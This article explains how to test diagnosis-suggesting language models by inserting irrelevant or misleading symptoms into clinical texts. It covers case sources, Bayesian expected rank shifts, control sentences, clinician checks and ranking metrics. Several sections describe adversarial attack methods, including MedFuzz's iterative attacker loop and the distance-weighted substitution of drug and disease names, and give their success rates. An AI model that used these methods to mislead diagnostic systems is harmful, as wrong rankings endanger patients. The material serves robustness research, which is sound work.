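# How inserted symptoms disrupt the diagnoses that clinical language models suggest

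## What diagnosis-suggesting models do and what the test asks

In differential diagnosis, a doctor lists the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, before tests narrow the list down. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can produce such a list from a clinical text about the patient, with the most likely disease first. This task is called diagnosis suggestion. Clinical texts often contain symptoms unrelated to the patient's disease, including some that point to a different one. The test deliberately adds one such symptom to a text and records how the correct disease's rank changes.

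A model's list of possible diagnoses can include the correct disease without ranking it first. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google model tuned for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AMIE ranked the correct disease first in 29% of the cases and included it among its ten suggestions in 59%. These cases are diagnostic puzzles, so the figures do not carry over to an ordinary clinic. Diagnostic programs that predate language models showed a similar gap. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a systematic review of these programs, reported the correct disease in first place in 28% and 23% of cases in two studies, and top-ten figures ranging from 44% to 78%.

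A diagnosis's place on the list matters because physicians usually investigate around three diagnoses, according to Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*. In their randomized trial, 22 physicians read 16 short case descriptions and wrote down up to three diagnoses for each; half of the physicians also saw a top-ten list from an AI system. Of the diagnoses that physicians with the list wrote down, 70% were on it, compared with 55% for physicians who had not seen it. The 55% is the overlap expected without any influence from the list, so the list accounts for about 15 percentage points. The difference was about the same in the eight cases where the list lacked the correct disease. This was an exploratory analysis at a single institution, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a later trial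 with a language model points the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 participants, top-choice accuracy was 76.1% among physicians who received flawed suggestions and 90.5% among those who received error-free ones.

European regulators have already cleared one such language model, Prof. Valmed, for medical diagnosis. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which it shortened the time per case in rheumatology but did not improve accuracy. A doctor who works faster has less time to notice that an inserted symptom has reordered the suggested diagnoses, though the trial did not examine this.

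### Two kinds of model, told apart by their output

An encoder model, from the same family as the 2018 language model BERT, turns a text into vectors (rows of numbers). A final layer then uses these vectors to compute a score for every disease on a fixed list. Sadi, Khan and Saber (2024), in *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification*, trained four such models on DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset of patients with 49 possible diseases, most of which involve coughs, sore throats or breathing. They rewrote each patient's record as a short first-person report of age, sex, medical history and symptoms. For each report, each model returned 49 scores between 0 and 1, and the suggested differential included every disease that scored 0.5 or more.

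On ordinary test cases, with no inserted symptoms, every model included the patient's actual disease in that differential at least 99.7% of the time, but ranked it among the five highest-scoring diseases in only 74% to 77% of cases. This is probably because training treated every disease in the reference differential as equally correct, which gave the patient's actual disease no priority over the others.

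A chat model, such as AMIE, is a generative model that follows instructions and writes its list of diseases as text. In *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and other chat models short clinical notes, averaging about 114 words, and compared the models' diagnoses with lists drawn up by physicians. The physicians' lists averaged 4.6 diagnoses and were unranked because ordering the diseases by likelihood proved too difficult. The study can therefore show whether a model's diagnoses match the physicians', but not whether the model ranks them correctly.

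An inserted symptom's possible effects depend on the form of the model's output. An encoder model ranks every disease on a fixed list and cannot suggest any other. A skin complaint in the text may change the scores, but no skin disease will be suggested unless the developers included one in the list. A chat model can name any disease, but its list is finite, so a disease that drops off it has no rank. It can also use any of a disease's names, so someone has to decide whether "venous thromboembolism" counts as a match for pulmonary embolism. McDuff and colleagues did this matching with both human raters and an automated judge, and obtained broadly similar results.

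Some systems fall between the two. In *Memorize and Rank* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues trained a generative model to treat each code in a standard catalogue of diseases as a single word in its vocabulary. The probabilities of those words rank the whole catalogue, as an encoder model's scores would. But the model predicts the diagnoses of a patient's next hospital visit mainly from a list of past diagnoses, so inserting a symptom into a clinical note has no direct counterpart.

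### An invented case

The following patient is invented, and so are all the lists below; no model produced them.

A 58-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, pain on breathing in, and a swollen calf. A scan later confirms that she has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. The model receives the note as it stood before the scan.

The clean text (the note before anyone adds to it) already allows several explanations. When pain on breathing in starts suddenly, Worsnop (2005) advises doctors to check for pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). The swollen calf makes embolism more likely, because the clots that cause it often form in the leg. A sensible list would put embolism first, above pneumothorax, pneumonia, pleurisy (inflammation of the lining of the lung) and pain from the chest wall.

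The irrelevant insertion is one sentence: "Her scalp has been itchy for several months." A symptom is irrelevant if it does not help to tell the candidate diseases apart, so its relevance depends on which diseases are candidates. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) uses nearly the same criterion for irrelevant text, though it scores a single submitted diagnosis rather than a ranked list. Itching that began with the breathlessness could be evidence of an allergic reaction, so the inserted sentence includes "for several months" to prevent that reading.

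The misleading insertion is also one sentence: "The chest pain can be reproduced by pressing on the ribs." A misleading symptom points towards a wrong disease, called the decoy diagnosis, but doesn't change the correct diagnosis. Here the decoy is chest-wall pain, caused by a strained muscle or an inflamed rib joint. The table shows what a model might return if it handled the scalp sentence well but the rib sentence badly.

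| Place | Clean text | Itchy scalp added | Rib tenderness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism | Chest-wall pain |
| 2 | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Pleurisy |
| 3 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
| 4 | Pleurisy | Pleurisy | Pulmonary embolism |
| 5 | Chest-wall pain | Scalp dermatitis | Pneumonia |

Whether the third list is a failure depends on how much chest tenderness counts against embolism. Many doctors take it as a sign against the disease. Le Gal, Testuz and colleagues (2005), in *Reproduction of chest pain by palpation*, tested this in 965 outpatients with suspected embolism. Embolism was present in 19.9% of patients whose pain returned on pressure and in 23.8% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.25). The likelihood ratio, the factor by which the finding multiplies the odds of embolism, was 0.83 (confidence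 interval 0.60 to 1.14). If a doctor thought embolism 50% likely before pressing on the chest, finding tenderness would make it about 45% likely, with a range of 38% to 53% across the confidence interval.

Choi (2003) is somewhat more favourable to the sign in *Chest wall tenderness*, a short review updated in 2011 to include this study and two others. Choi concludes that tenderness seems to make embolism less likely but does not rule it out, and that the three studies are too uneven to support a firmer conclusion. Xantus, Burke and Kanizsai (2021) note in *Previously undiagnosed scoliosis presenting as pleuritic chest pain in the emergency department* that embolism can itself make the chest wall tender by inflaming the lining of the lung.

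So some change in the ranking is defensible. A model that raised chest-wall pain from fifth place to third would be weighing the finding much as Choi does. Dropping embolism to fourth would not be defensible, because a strained chest wall doesn't explain the swollen calf. With the itchy scalp, though, any drop in the correct disease's rank is an error.

### What "adversarial" means, and where such sentences come from

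An insertion is adversarial when the tester chooses it to make the model fail, even if no one means to harm the patient or the hospital. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for language models in healthcare, uses the related term "adversarial noise" for subtle, plausible changes to medical questions that can mislead a model while the text still reads fluently. When a tester tries several plausible symptoms and keeps the most damaging one, the result shows how badly a list of suggested diagnoses can go wrong, but it will usually overstate how often this happens on a normal working day.

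The inserted sentences are ordinary. One source of such sentences is the copied-forward note, in which a doctor pastes yesterday's text into today's. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked the copied text in 173 notes by resident physicians in one intensive care unit. Every note contained copied text, and in 86% of the notes that text had at least one error. Of the 521 errors, however, 61% were omissions, which remove information. Another 11% were statements that had once been true and no longer were, the type closest to a stale symptom. Most of the errors concerned assessments and treatment plans. The study shows that outdated text is carried from note to note, but it gives no rate for stray symptoms. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* points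 out that doctors can also copy the review of systems, the part of a note that lists the patient's signs and symptoms, so symptoms can be carried forward in the same way.

Wrong entries are a related source. Clinicians questioned for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted that they forget to update pasted text, and named pasting text into the wrong patient's chart as a risk. If that had happened here, the rib tenderness in the woman's note would belong to another patient.

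A second illness produces real symptoms. The woman, for example, might have strained a chest muscle the week before. In *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of patients with two conditions at once, GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings opened the consultation about twice as often as the other, although the two were equally severe. Both conditions were correct answers, so this is not a decoy in the sense used above. The result still shows that one illness's findings can displace another illness from the list of suggested diagnoses, and that the position of those findings in the text may matter.

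Some patients answer an open question by mentioning everything, such as an itchy scalp, a bad knee and poor sleep, and the doctor or a transcription program writes it all down. Both the extra symptoms and the patient's wording can disrupt a model's diagnoses. *Same Illness, Different Voice*, a 2026 study of clinical language models, found that accuracy falls when the same clinical facts appear in a patient's own voice, with no symptom added. A test of inserted symptoms therefore has to keep the style of the note constant. If the itchy scalp were described in chatty first-person prose in a terse clinical note, the change in style could cause a drop in rank.

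### What the test asks

In the table, adding rib tenderness moves pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis, from first place to fourth, while adding an itchy scalp leaves it first and changes only the end of the list. A test that checks only whether the top suggestion is correct would catch the rib tenderness case. It would miss a correct diagnosis falling from second place to ninth, because the top suggestion was wrong both before and after the change.

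Whether the movement shows depends on the cutoff, which is the number of top suggestions that count. The hit rate at a cutoff is the share of cases whose correct disease is among those suggestions. The woman's embolism drops out of the top one and the top three but stays in the top five, so a report of top-five results alone would record no harm. Real measurements can also conflict. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models by adding misleading input from a clinician, which is closer to an opinion than to a symptom. The correct diagnosis appeared less often in the top three in all 21 models, but its average rank worsened in only 17, so average rank alone would have missed the harm in the other four.

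The remaining question is whether inserted symptoms affect encoder models and chat models differently. They could plausibly disrupt both. Encoder models may learn from a narrow range of sentences; Sadi and colleagues built their patient reports from templates for 223 questions and paraphrased only part of the training data. Chat models have seen far more varied text, but *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that their fluent output can be based on spurious associations between words.

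Sadi and colleagues came close to an answer for encoder models. With a doctor's help, they wrote 100 new patient reports, some with symptoms that the training data usually lacked. The standard BERT model's F1, which measures agreement between the suggested and reference differentials from 0 to 100%, was 97.4% on the ordinary test cases and 63.7% on the new reports. But the new reports also switched to the third person, used paragraphs instead of lists and put several facts in one sentence, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop the added symptoms caused. F1 also doesn't account for the order of the suggested diagnoses. To separate the causes, a tester has to give both kinds of model the same cases and change one sentence at a time.

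## Choosing the cases and writing the inserted symptoms

A tester who changes one sentence at a time needs cases with a known diagnosis. The tester also needs to work out beforehand how each sentence should affect the list of suggested diagnoses. Most cases come from synthetic patient records, hospital notes or exam questions.

### Where the cases come from

DDXPlus, the synthetic dataset on which Sadi and colleagues trained their encoder models, is the easiest to work with. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (*DDXPlus*, 2022) generated its roughly 1.3 million patients from a commercial knowledge base that draws on more than 20,000 medical papers. Their program picked a disease, then drew symptoms and items of medical history according to how often each occurs with that disease at the patient's age and sex. The dataset covers 49 diseases, 110 symptoms and 113 items of history, and an average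 patient has about ten symptoms and three items of history. A rule-based diagnostic system then processed each record and produced a differential that gave each listed disease a probability. A tester therefore has a reference ranking for each patient and can count how often any symptom accompanies any disease in the records.

Patients generated this way are somewhat unrealistic. After setting the disease, age and sex, the program drew most symptoms independently of one another. Real symptoms cluster, so some synthetic patients have combinations that a doctor would rarely see. Fansi Tchango and colleagues also raised the rates of very rare diseases to 10% and cut those of the most common to 100%, so the mix of 49 diseases, which includes Ebola, doesn't match that of any real clinic.

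The reference differentials need checking before any symptoms are inserted, because the patient's actual disease ranks first in only a little over 70% of them. In one published example, a 79-year-old woman has a collapsed lung, but her differential ranks it seventh, with a probability of 0.06, and unstable angina first, with 0.26. A model that reproduced this ranking perfectly would miss her disease at every cutoff up to the top six. A doctor who reviewed her record found that it lacked key questions about the heart, to which she would have answered "no". Since the records leave out many such negative answers, an inserted symptom rarely contradicts anything already in the text.

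Real notes are available from MIMIC, a freely accessible database of critical-care patients. Fansi Tchango and colleagues rejected it for their purpose because it often lacks data on symptoms. *H-DDx* (2025) mentions the same gap and instead uses 730 cases from DDXPlus, sampled to keep the original mix of diseases. MIMIC's free-text notes do mention symptoms, but these are mixed in with test results, treatments and often the diagnosis itself, which the tester has to remove. A note may also contain a stray symptom copied into it before the tester inserts any.

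Exam vignettes, the short invented cases in medical exams, avoid this uncertainty. According to Microsoft Research's blog post on *MedFuzz*, a robustness test, readers can assume that each question has one correct answer and that the facts given are accurate, complete and enough to find it. These conditions, which real notes seldom meet, make it easy to judge a fall in the correct disease's rank. But vignettes also come with answer options, which the tester must delete to get a ranked list instead of a single choice. A model may also have seen the questions in training, and Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in the *MedFuzz* paper that their method does not address this problem.

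Published case reports lie between notes and vignettes. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, split such reports into single observations and had three language models mark the point at which the evidence first ruled out nine alternative diagnoses. The researchers kept only cases where all three models agreed, and 1,050 of 36,020 usable reports passed all the filters. A tester can use the marked point to insert a symptom before or after the text settles the diagnosis. But the strict filtering favours clear-cut cases, and five graduate students with medical backgrounds, not practising doctors, checked them.

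DDXPlus is the practical starting point for comparing encoder and chat models because both can rank its 49 diseases. A smaller set of hospital notes can then be used to test whether the results hold for real clinical prose.

### How far the list should move

Whether a symptom is irrelevant or misleading depends on how often it occurs with each candidate disease. Bayes' rule turns these frequencies into a new ranking. The tester multiplies each disease's starting probability by the symptom's likelihood, which is the probability of the symptom in a patient with that disease. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the results add up to 1:

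P(disease | symptom) = P(disease) × P(symptom | disease) ÷ sum of these products over all diseases

Suppose diseases A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A symptom that is equally likely under all three shrinks every product by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same and the list should not change. The table shows how the probabilities change with a symptom that is four times as likely under B as under A or C.

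| Disease | Starting probability | Likelihood of the symptom | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.11 |

B should now lead. If a model still ranks A first, its ranking does not reflect the evidence, even if A later turns out to be the patient's disease. A started 1.67 times as likely as B, so any symptom that favours B over A by more than that factor, even if by less than fourfold, is enough to put B ahead.

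A changed list is therefore an error only if the rest of the text still establishes the diagnosis or makes the symptom uninformative. For example, a scan result with a likelihood of 0.95 under A and 0.01 under B and C would by itself raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.99. The symptom would then lower it only to 0.97, assuming that the scan result and the symptom are independent within each disease. If the text instead attributes the symptom to something that the patient has whichever disease is correct, the symptom is about equally likely under all three and should not change the list.

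In the invented case of the woman with pulmonary embolism, the note stops before the scan, so the diagnosis is still open. If the tester added the scan result, embolism should stay in first place despite the rib tenderness, but the test would be easy because a model could copy the diagnosis from the scan report. The tester could instead give a cause for the tenderness, such as "She bruised her ribs in a fall last week." But bruised ribs could also explain why breathing in hurts, which would make the decoy diagnosis of chest-wall pain more plausible.

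The tester can also leave the note as it is and calculate whether the inserted symptom should change the leading diagnosis. The figures of Le Gal and colleagues imply that pressing on the chest reproduced the pain in roughly one embolism patient in six. Even if it did so in every patient with chest-wall pain, tenderness would be only about six times as likely with chest-wall pain as with embolism. Suppose a doctor who has read about the breathlessness and the swollen calf puts embolism at 0.60 and chest-wall pain at 0.05. After the tenderness is added, embolism is still about twice as likely, so a list headed by chest-wall pain is wrong. If the doctor had started at 0.40 and 0.10, chest-wall pain would be more likely. Whether the model's answer counts as an error therefore depends on the starting probabilities, so doctors should write them down before the test.

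### Number, place, voice and control

Adding one symptom per text gives the clearest result, because a tester who adds several cannot tell which one changed the suggested diagnoses. *CLIMB* adds one or two everyday complaints to each patient, sampled according to how common they are in each sex. The number does not depend on how many diseases the patient has, so the extra complaints cannot explain why models do worse on patients with several diseases. A single added symptom also makes up a larger share of the findings in a short text. The woman's note contains three findings, so rib tenderness becomes one of four, while in an average DDXPlus record it would be one of eleven.

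The position of the inserted sentence can matter as much as its content. Feng and colleagues showed models one observation at a time and let them either wait or submit a single final diagnosis. Changing only the order of the observations before the decisive one altered the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons. Some of this probably comes from models that answered before they had seen everything. A model that reads a whole note before ranking diseases cannot do this, so the effect on ranked lists may be smaller. In a separate experiment on 318 cases, they inserted misleading evidence early in the case, one step before the diagnosis was settled, or one step after. A tester can do the same in a note by placing the rib sentence at the start, just before the swollen calf, or just after it.

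The writer must also choose who reports the inserted symptom. *MedDialBench* (2026) has models interview simulated patients, some of whom invent symptoms. One patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs, but described the stiff neck and light sensitivity of meningitis. Claude asked about medication, learned that the patient took the antipsychotic haloperidol, and made the correct diagnosis, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked about medication. A model that reads a finished note cannot ask questions, so it can challenge a false symptom reported by the patient only if the note already contains the facts that would expose it.

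The safest wording for an inserted symptom reports a finding without interpreting it, because a model may follow a clinician's interpretation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* found that expert input improved the average rank of the correct diagnosis in 20 of 21 models, so following a clinician's lead often helps. If the tester writes "this looks muscular" instead of "the chest pain can be reproduced by pressing on the ribs", a worse list of diagnoses may be due to the clinician's opinion rather than the symptom.

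Even a neutral sentence can change a model's output, so the test needs a control insertion of the same length, in the same position, with no clinical content. For the rib sentence, which has eleven words, a suitable control is "The parking ticket can be validated by asking at the desk," which also has eleven. If embolism drops out of the top three in 12 of 100 notes after the rib sentence and in 5 after the parking sentence, only about 7 of the 12 losses are due to the tenderness.

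Feng and colleagues compared repeating an observation with adding irrelevant text, two changes that should both be harmless. The model's next response differed between them in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Repetition may look like emphasis, so it is a doubtful control. The tester should also run the unaltered note twice, since a chat model can return different lists of diagnoses for the same note.

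### Three ways to produce the insertions

The most transparent way to choose an inserted symptom is to take it from another disease's profile. In DDXPlus, the tester picks a decoy diagnosis and looks for a symptom that is common in patients with the decoy and uncommon, but not absent, in patients with the correct disease. For an irrelevant symptom, the tester looks for one that is about equally common under all the candidates. If a symptom never occurs with the correct disease in the records, Bayes' rule gives that disease a probability of zero, even though a real patient with any disease can have an itchy scalp. Such symptoms need a small background rate, and a sensible model is the source *CLIMB* uses, a set of published figures on everyday complaints. *CLIMB* also rejects combinations of diseases whose findings contradict each other, and inserted symptoms should pass the same check.

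A language model can instead write the inserted sentence. It can match the style of the note and is not limited to the 110 symptoms in DDXPlus. But no one has counted how often the symptom it chooses occurs with each disease, so applying Bayes' rule requires a clinician to estimate those frequencies. The model may also choose a symptom that changes the correct diagnosis, even when instructed not to.

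The third way is to keep trying sentences until one works. MedFuzz is named after fuzzing, in which testers feed a program unexpected input until it breaks. Ness and colleagues used 1,181 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. An attacker model, always GPT-4, was given the correct answer and rewrote the question, and a target model then answered it. If the target still answered correctly, the attacker received the target's reasoning and its confidence in each option, analysed why the attempt had failed, and tried again, up to five times. The target did not see earlier attempts. The attacker could add only patient characteristics, such as income, origin or habits, that appealed to medical stereotypes and left the correct answer unchanged.

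The test scored a single multiple-choice answer, not a ranked list. The blog post from Microsoft Research gives the accuracy of seven models:

| Target model | Original questions | After one attempt | After four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 87.3% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.9% | 66.4% | 48.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
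| GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 48.5% | 33.0% |
| Medllama3-v20 | 59.0% | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| Meditron-70B | 47.7% | 29.5% | 13.4% |

After four attacks, GPT-4 and Claude both score more than ten points below the average human score on unaltered exams, which is 76.6%, but the paper and the blog post describe them as still comparable to humans after five.

Some of the decline would occur without any attack. The attacker stops at the first wrong answer, so extra attempts can only lower the score. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time, whatever the wording, will give at least one wrong answer in four tries about 19% of the time. Ness and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary between runs, and the accuracy figures include no comparison in which the target answers the original question repeatedly. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the decline the added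 details caused.

Ness and colleagues tested whether individual successful attacks could be due to chance. For a successful attack, GPT-4 wrote 30 "control fuzzes", which kept the grammar and word count of the added text but changed its content. They counted how many controls shifted the probability of the correct answer at least as much as the attack had. The paper describes four cases but lists five p-values: below 1/30, then 0.1, 0.16, 0.5 and 0.63. A p-value of 0.63 means that about 19 of the 30 controls had at least as large an effect as the attack. Only the first result is convincing, even though doctors had picked these cases from the ten attacks that GPT-4 ranked highest.

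That first case concerns a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added poverty, frequent hospital visits, herbal remedies, parents from a region where the blood disorder HbC is common, and a sibling with alpha-thalassaemia. GPT-3.5 then switched its answer to HbC. The switch was a mistake, because the curved cells in the boy's blood sample still point to sickle cell disease. But the family and regional history are more than stereotypes, and Ness and colleagues acknowledge that they make the wrong options more likely. The control wasn't neutral either, because one version put the parents in a region where malaria is common, and malaria can cause both jaundice and anaemia. A control sentence about parking avoids this problem but doesn't match the subject of the attack.

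In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced a drug or disease name in one of the wrong answer options and left the patient's description unchanged. They drew replacements from lists of about 2,300 drugs and 9,800 diseases. The chance of drawing a name was proportional to its distance in meaning from the correct answer, raised to a power *n*. A negative *n* favours names close to the correct answer, a positive *n* favours distant ones, and zero makes every name equally likely. In one question, replacing metoprolol with N-acetylglucosamine in option C changed the model's answer from the correct option, B, to the unaltered option D.

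Comparing the chosen names with random draws makes the results easier to interpret. With one try per question, random disease names succeeded against GPT-3.5 in 8.6% of cases on MedQA, and names chosen by distance succeeded in 11.5%. Flan-T5-xl, a much smaller model, was easier to mislead. On disease questions from Indian medical exams, random names succeeded 23.8% of the time with one try and 47.1% with eight, while chosen names reached 61.7% with eight. Extra tries alone roughly doubled the success rate, and choosing names by distance added about 15 percentage points. Xian and colleagues also tuned *n* to find the most successful values, which somewhat inflates the results for the chosen names.

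These figures again concern single answers, and a model that suggests diagnoses has no answer options to alter, but the method of comparison still applies. A tester who searches for damaging symptoms should report the result for one random symptom, for as many random symptoms as the search tried, and for the search itself.

### Having clinicians check the sentences

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of model robustness published up to September 2025. They judged only 11 to be clinically plausible, with 19 implausible and 3 mixed. Of the 19 implausible studies, 15 relied on what the review calls intentional misrepresentation, meaning input designed to deceive the model. Three used input that no clinical process would produce, such as text with medical terms replaced by a mask symbol, and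 one swapped a basic attribute of the patient, such as gender. Experts were involved in 19 of the 33 studies, but only eight of those were judged plausible.

Two physicians made these judgments by discussion, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective. Some of the coding is questionable. They list MedFuzz as having no expert involvement, although its medical co-authors reviewed the successful attacks. They also class MedFuzz and MedDistractQA, a test that adds distracting sentences to exam questions, as intentional misrepresentation. That classification depends largely on the tester's purpose, but a model receives only the text, and a sentence written to distract can be identical to one that a doctor pasted in by mistake. The review's own rules for borderline cases allow for this by treating false information as plausible if it could come from a patient's faulty memory, a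 handover mistake or incomplete documentation.

Those rules and the Bayes calculation together suggest a checking procedure. At least two clinicians should carry it out independently, before anyone runs the model:

1. Read the clean text without seeing the recorded diagnosis, and write down a ranked list with rough probabilities. If the recorded disease is not near the top, drop the case or use it only at longer cutoffs.
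2. Read the new sentence in place and name an ordinary way it could have got there, such as a copied note, a second illness or a patient's mistake. Reject it if the only explanation is an intention to deceive.
3. Look for contradictions with the patient's age, sex, history and other findings.
4. Estimate how likely the symptom is under the correct disease and under each close rival, then work out the new ranking. Decide whether the list should stay the same, shift slightly or have a new leader.
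5. Put the control sentence through the same steps, to make sure that it has no clinical meaning.

If the clinicians disagree at step 4, the case has no agreed right answer, and the tester should report it separately. If they agree that the decoy should now rank first, the case no longer measures disruption. It can still test whether a model responds to evidence that should change the diagnosis, which is the purpose of MedEinst, a benchmark of deliberately altered cases.

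When a test is too large for clinicians to check every inserted sentence, they can check a random sample. The sample should include sentences that had no effect on the model, because successful attacks alone can't show what share of all insertions were unfair. A model's own explanation can't replace this check. Ness and colleagues found that in 10% to 20% of successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the explanation mentioned none of the added details.

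## Measuring disruption at different cutoffs

After clinicians approve the inserted sentences, the tester runs the model on each clean text and its altered version, and records the correct disease's rank in both lists. Most measures of disruption need only these two ranks. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of cases, *r* is the correct disease's rank on clean text, and *s* is its rank after insertion. Every list has the same length, *K*, and a disease missing from a list gets the rank *K* + 1, which is 11 for lists of ten.

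| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hit rate at k | cases whose correct disease has rank k or better ÷ n |
| Disruption at k | hit rate at k on clean text − hit rate at k after insertion |
| Rank displacement (one case) | s − r |
| Mean reciprocal rank | sum of 1 ÷ rank over all cases ÷ n, with 0 for a missing disease |
| Attack success rate at k | cases with r ≤ k and s > k ÷ cases with r ≤ k |
| Overlap at k | diseases in both top-k lists ÷ diseases in at least one of them |

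### Ten invented cases

The table below gives invented ranks for ten cases with lists of ten. A positive displacement is a fall.

| Case | Clean rank | Rank after insertion | Displacement | Cutoffs where the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| F | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| G | 3 | 3 | 0 | none |
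| H | 4 | 1 | −3 | 1 to 3, as a gain |
| I | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 to 8 |
| J | 11 (absent) | 11 (absent) | 0 | none |

Counting hits at four cutoffs gives these results:

| Cutoff | Clean hit rate | Hit rate after insertion | Disruption | Hits lost | Hits gained | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 2 | 1 | 29% |
| 5 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 1 | 0 | 13% |
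| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Disruption is 10 points at cutoffs 1, 3 and 5, but the cases behind it differ. At cutoff 1, the model loses C and D, half of its four hits, and gains H. The net loss of one hit understates the damage by half, because the improvement in case H doesn't help the patient in case D. At cutoff 5, the model loses only F and gains nothing.

The attack success rate leaves out gains, so it shows the damage at cutoff 1 more clearly. But its denominator, the number of clean hits, changes with the cutoff and the model. A model with four clean hits reaches a rate of 50% by losing two, whereas one with 90 would have to lose 45. A report should therefore give the numbers of hits lost and gained next to both rates. MedEinst's Bias Trap Rate also counts only cases that the model first got right, but MedEinst's alterations change the correct diagnosis.

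Mean reciprocal rank falls from 0.575 to 0.486 in these cases. This measure gives most weight to the top of the list, which suits a user who rarely reads past the first suggestion. A fall from first to second place lowers a case's score by 0.5, while case I's fall from sixth to ninth lowers its score by only 0.06. Changes in different cases can also cancel out, as case H's rise from fourth to first exactly offsets case D's fall from first to fourth.

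Overlap measures how much of the list changed, whether or not the change involved the correct disease. For the woman with pulmonary embolism, adding an itchy scalp replaced chest-wall pain with scalp dermatitis in fifth place. The two top-five lists share four of their six distinct diseases, an overlap of 0.67. Adding rib tenderness left the same five diseases in a different order, so the overlap is 1.0 even though embolism fell to fourth. At cutoff 3, the overlap is instead 1.0 for the itchy scalp and 0.2 for the rib tenderness. Overlap is useful for finding instability, but it can't show whether the instability harmed the patient.

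None of these measures can detect a shift too small to change the order of the diagnoses. A model's probability for the correct disease could drop from 0.60 to 0.35 while that disease still ranked first. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* therefore also tracks the model's probability for a chosen wrong diagnosis. An encoder model's scores allow a similar check on the decoy diagnosis. A chat model has to state its probabilities in words, and those probabilities may not match how often it is right.

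### Why a fall shows at some cutoffs only

At cutoff k, the model scores a hit on clean text if *r* ≤ k, and after insertion if *s* ≤ k. The insertion therefore removes a hit only when *r* ≤ k < *s*, so a fall from rank *r* to rank *s* shows only at cutoffs from *r* to *s* − 1. Embolism's fall from first to fourth, for example, shows only at cutoffs 1, 2 and 3.

The number of cutoffs in that range is *s* − *r*, the rank displacement. Adding up a case's lost hits over all cutoffs from 1 to *K* therefore gives its displacement, with a rise counting as negative. Averaging over the cases gives a general rule:

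disruption at 1 + disruption at 2 + … + disruption at K = mean rank displacement, with every rank beyond K counted as K + 1

The displacements in the ten cases add up to 8, so their mean is 0.8. Disruption is 0.1 at each cutoff from 1 to 8 and zero at 9 and 10, which also adds up to 0.8. If the tester had asked for lists of five, the mean displacement and the summed disruption would both be 0.5, because the lists would not show the fall from sixth to ninth place.

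Mean displacement is thus a total over all cutoffs, and different patterns can produce the same total. If eight of ten correct diseases fell from first to second place, the mean would again be 0.8, but disruption would be 80 percentage points at cutoff 1 and zero at every other cutoff. Gains at longer cutoffs can also cancel out losses at shorter ones, which would explain why average rank did not reflect some of the harm from misleading clinician input. A graph of disruption at every cutoff avoids both problems.

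### Choosing the cutoff

The cutoff should reflect how many suggestions the user considers. Harada and colleagues' figure of about three diagnoses per patient makes 3 a sensible main cutoff for physicians. Cutoff 1 matters even when the user sees more suggestions, according to Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, some with help from GPT-4. Its five-item lists had the correct disease first in 65% of cases and included it in 80%. Radiologists who saw the list adopted a wrong first suggestion 63.3% of the time when its explanation was sound and 80.0% of the time when the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw a single wrong diagnosis adopted it 25.0% and 30.6% of the time, respectively.

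By these percentages, the first suggestion was wrong in seven cases, three of which had the correct disease further down the list. The comparison is rough because there are so few cases and the two formats had different numbers of errors. But it gives reason to doubt that listing the correct disease fourth protects the patient.

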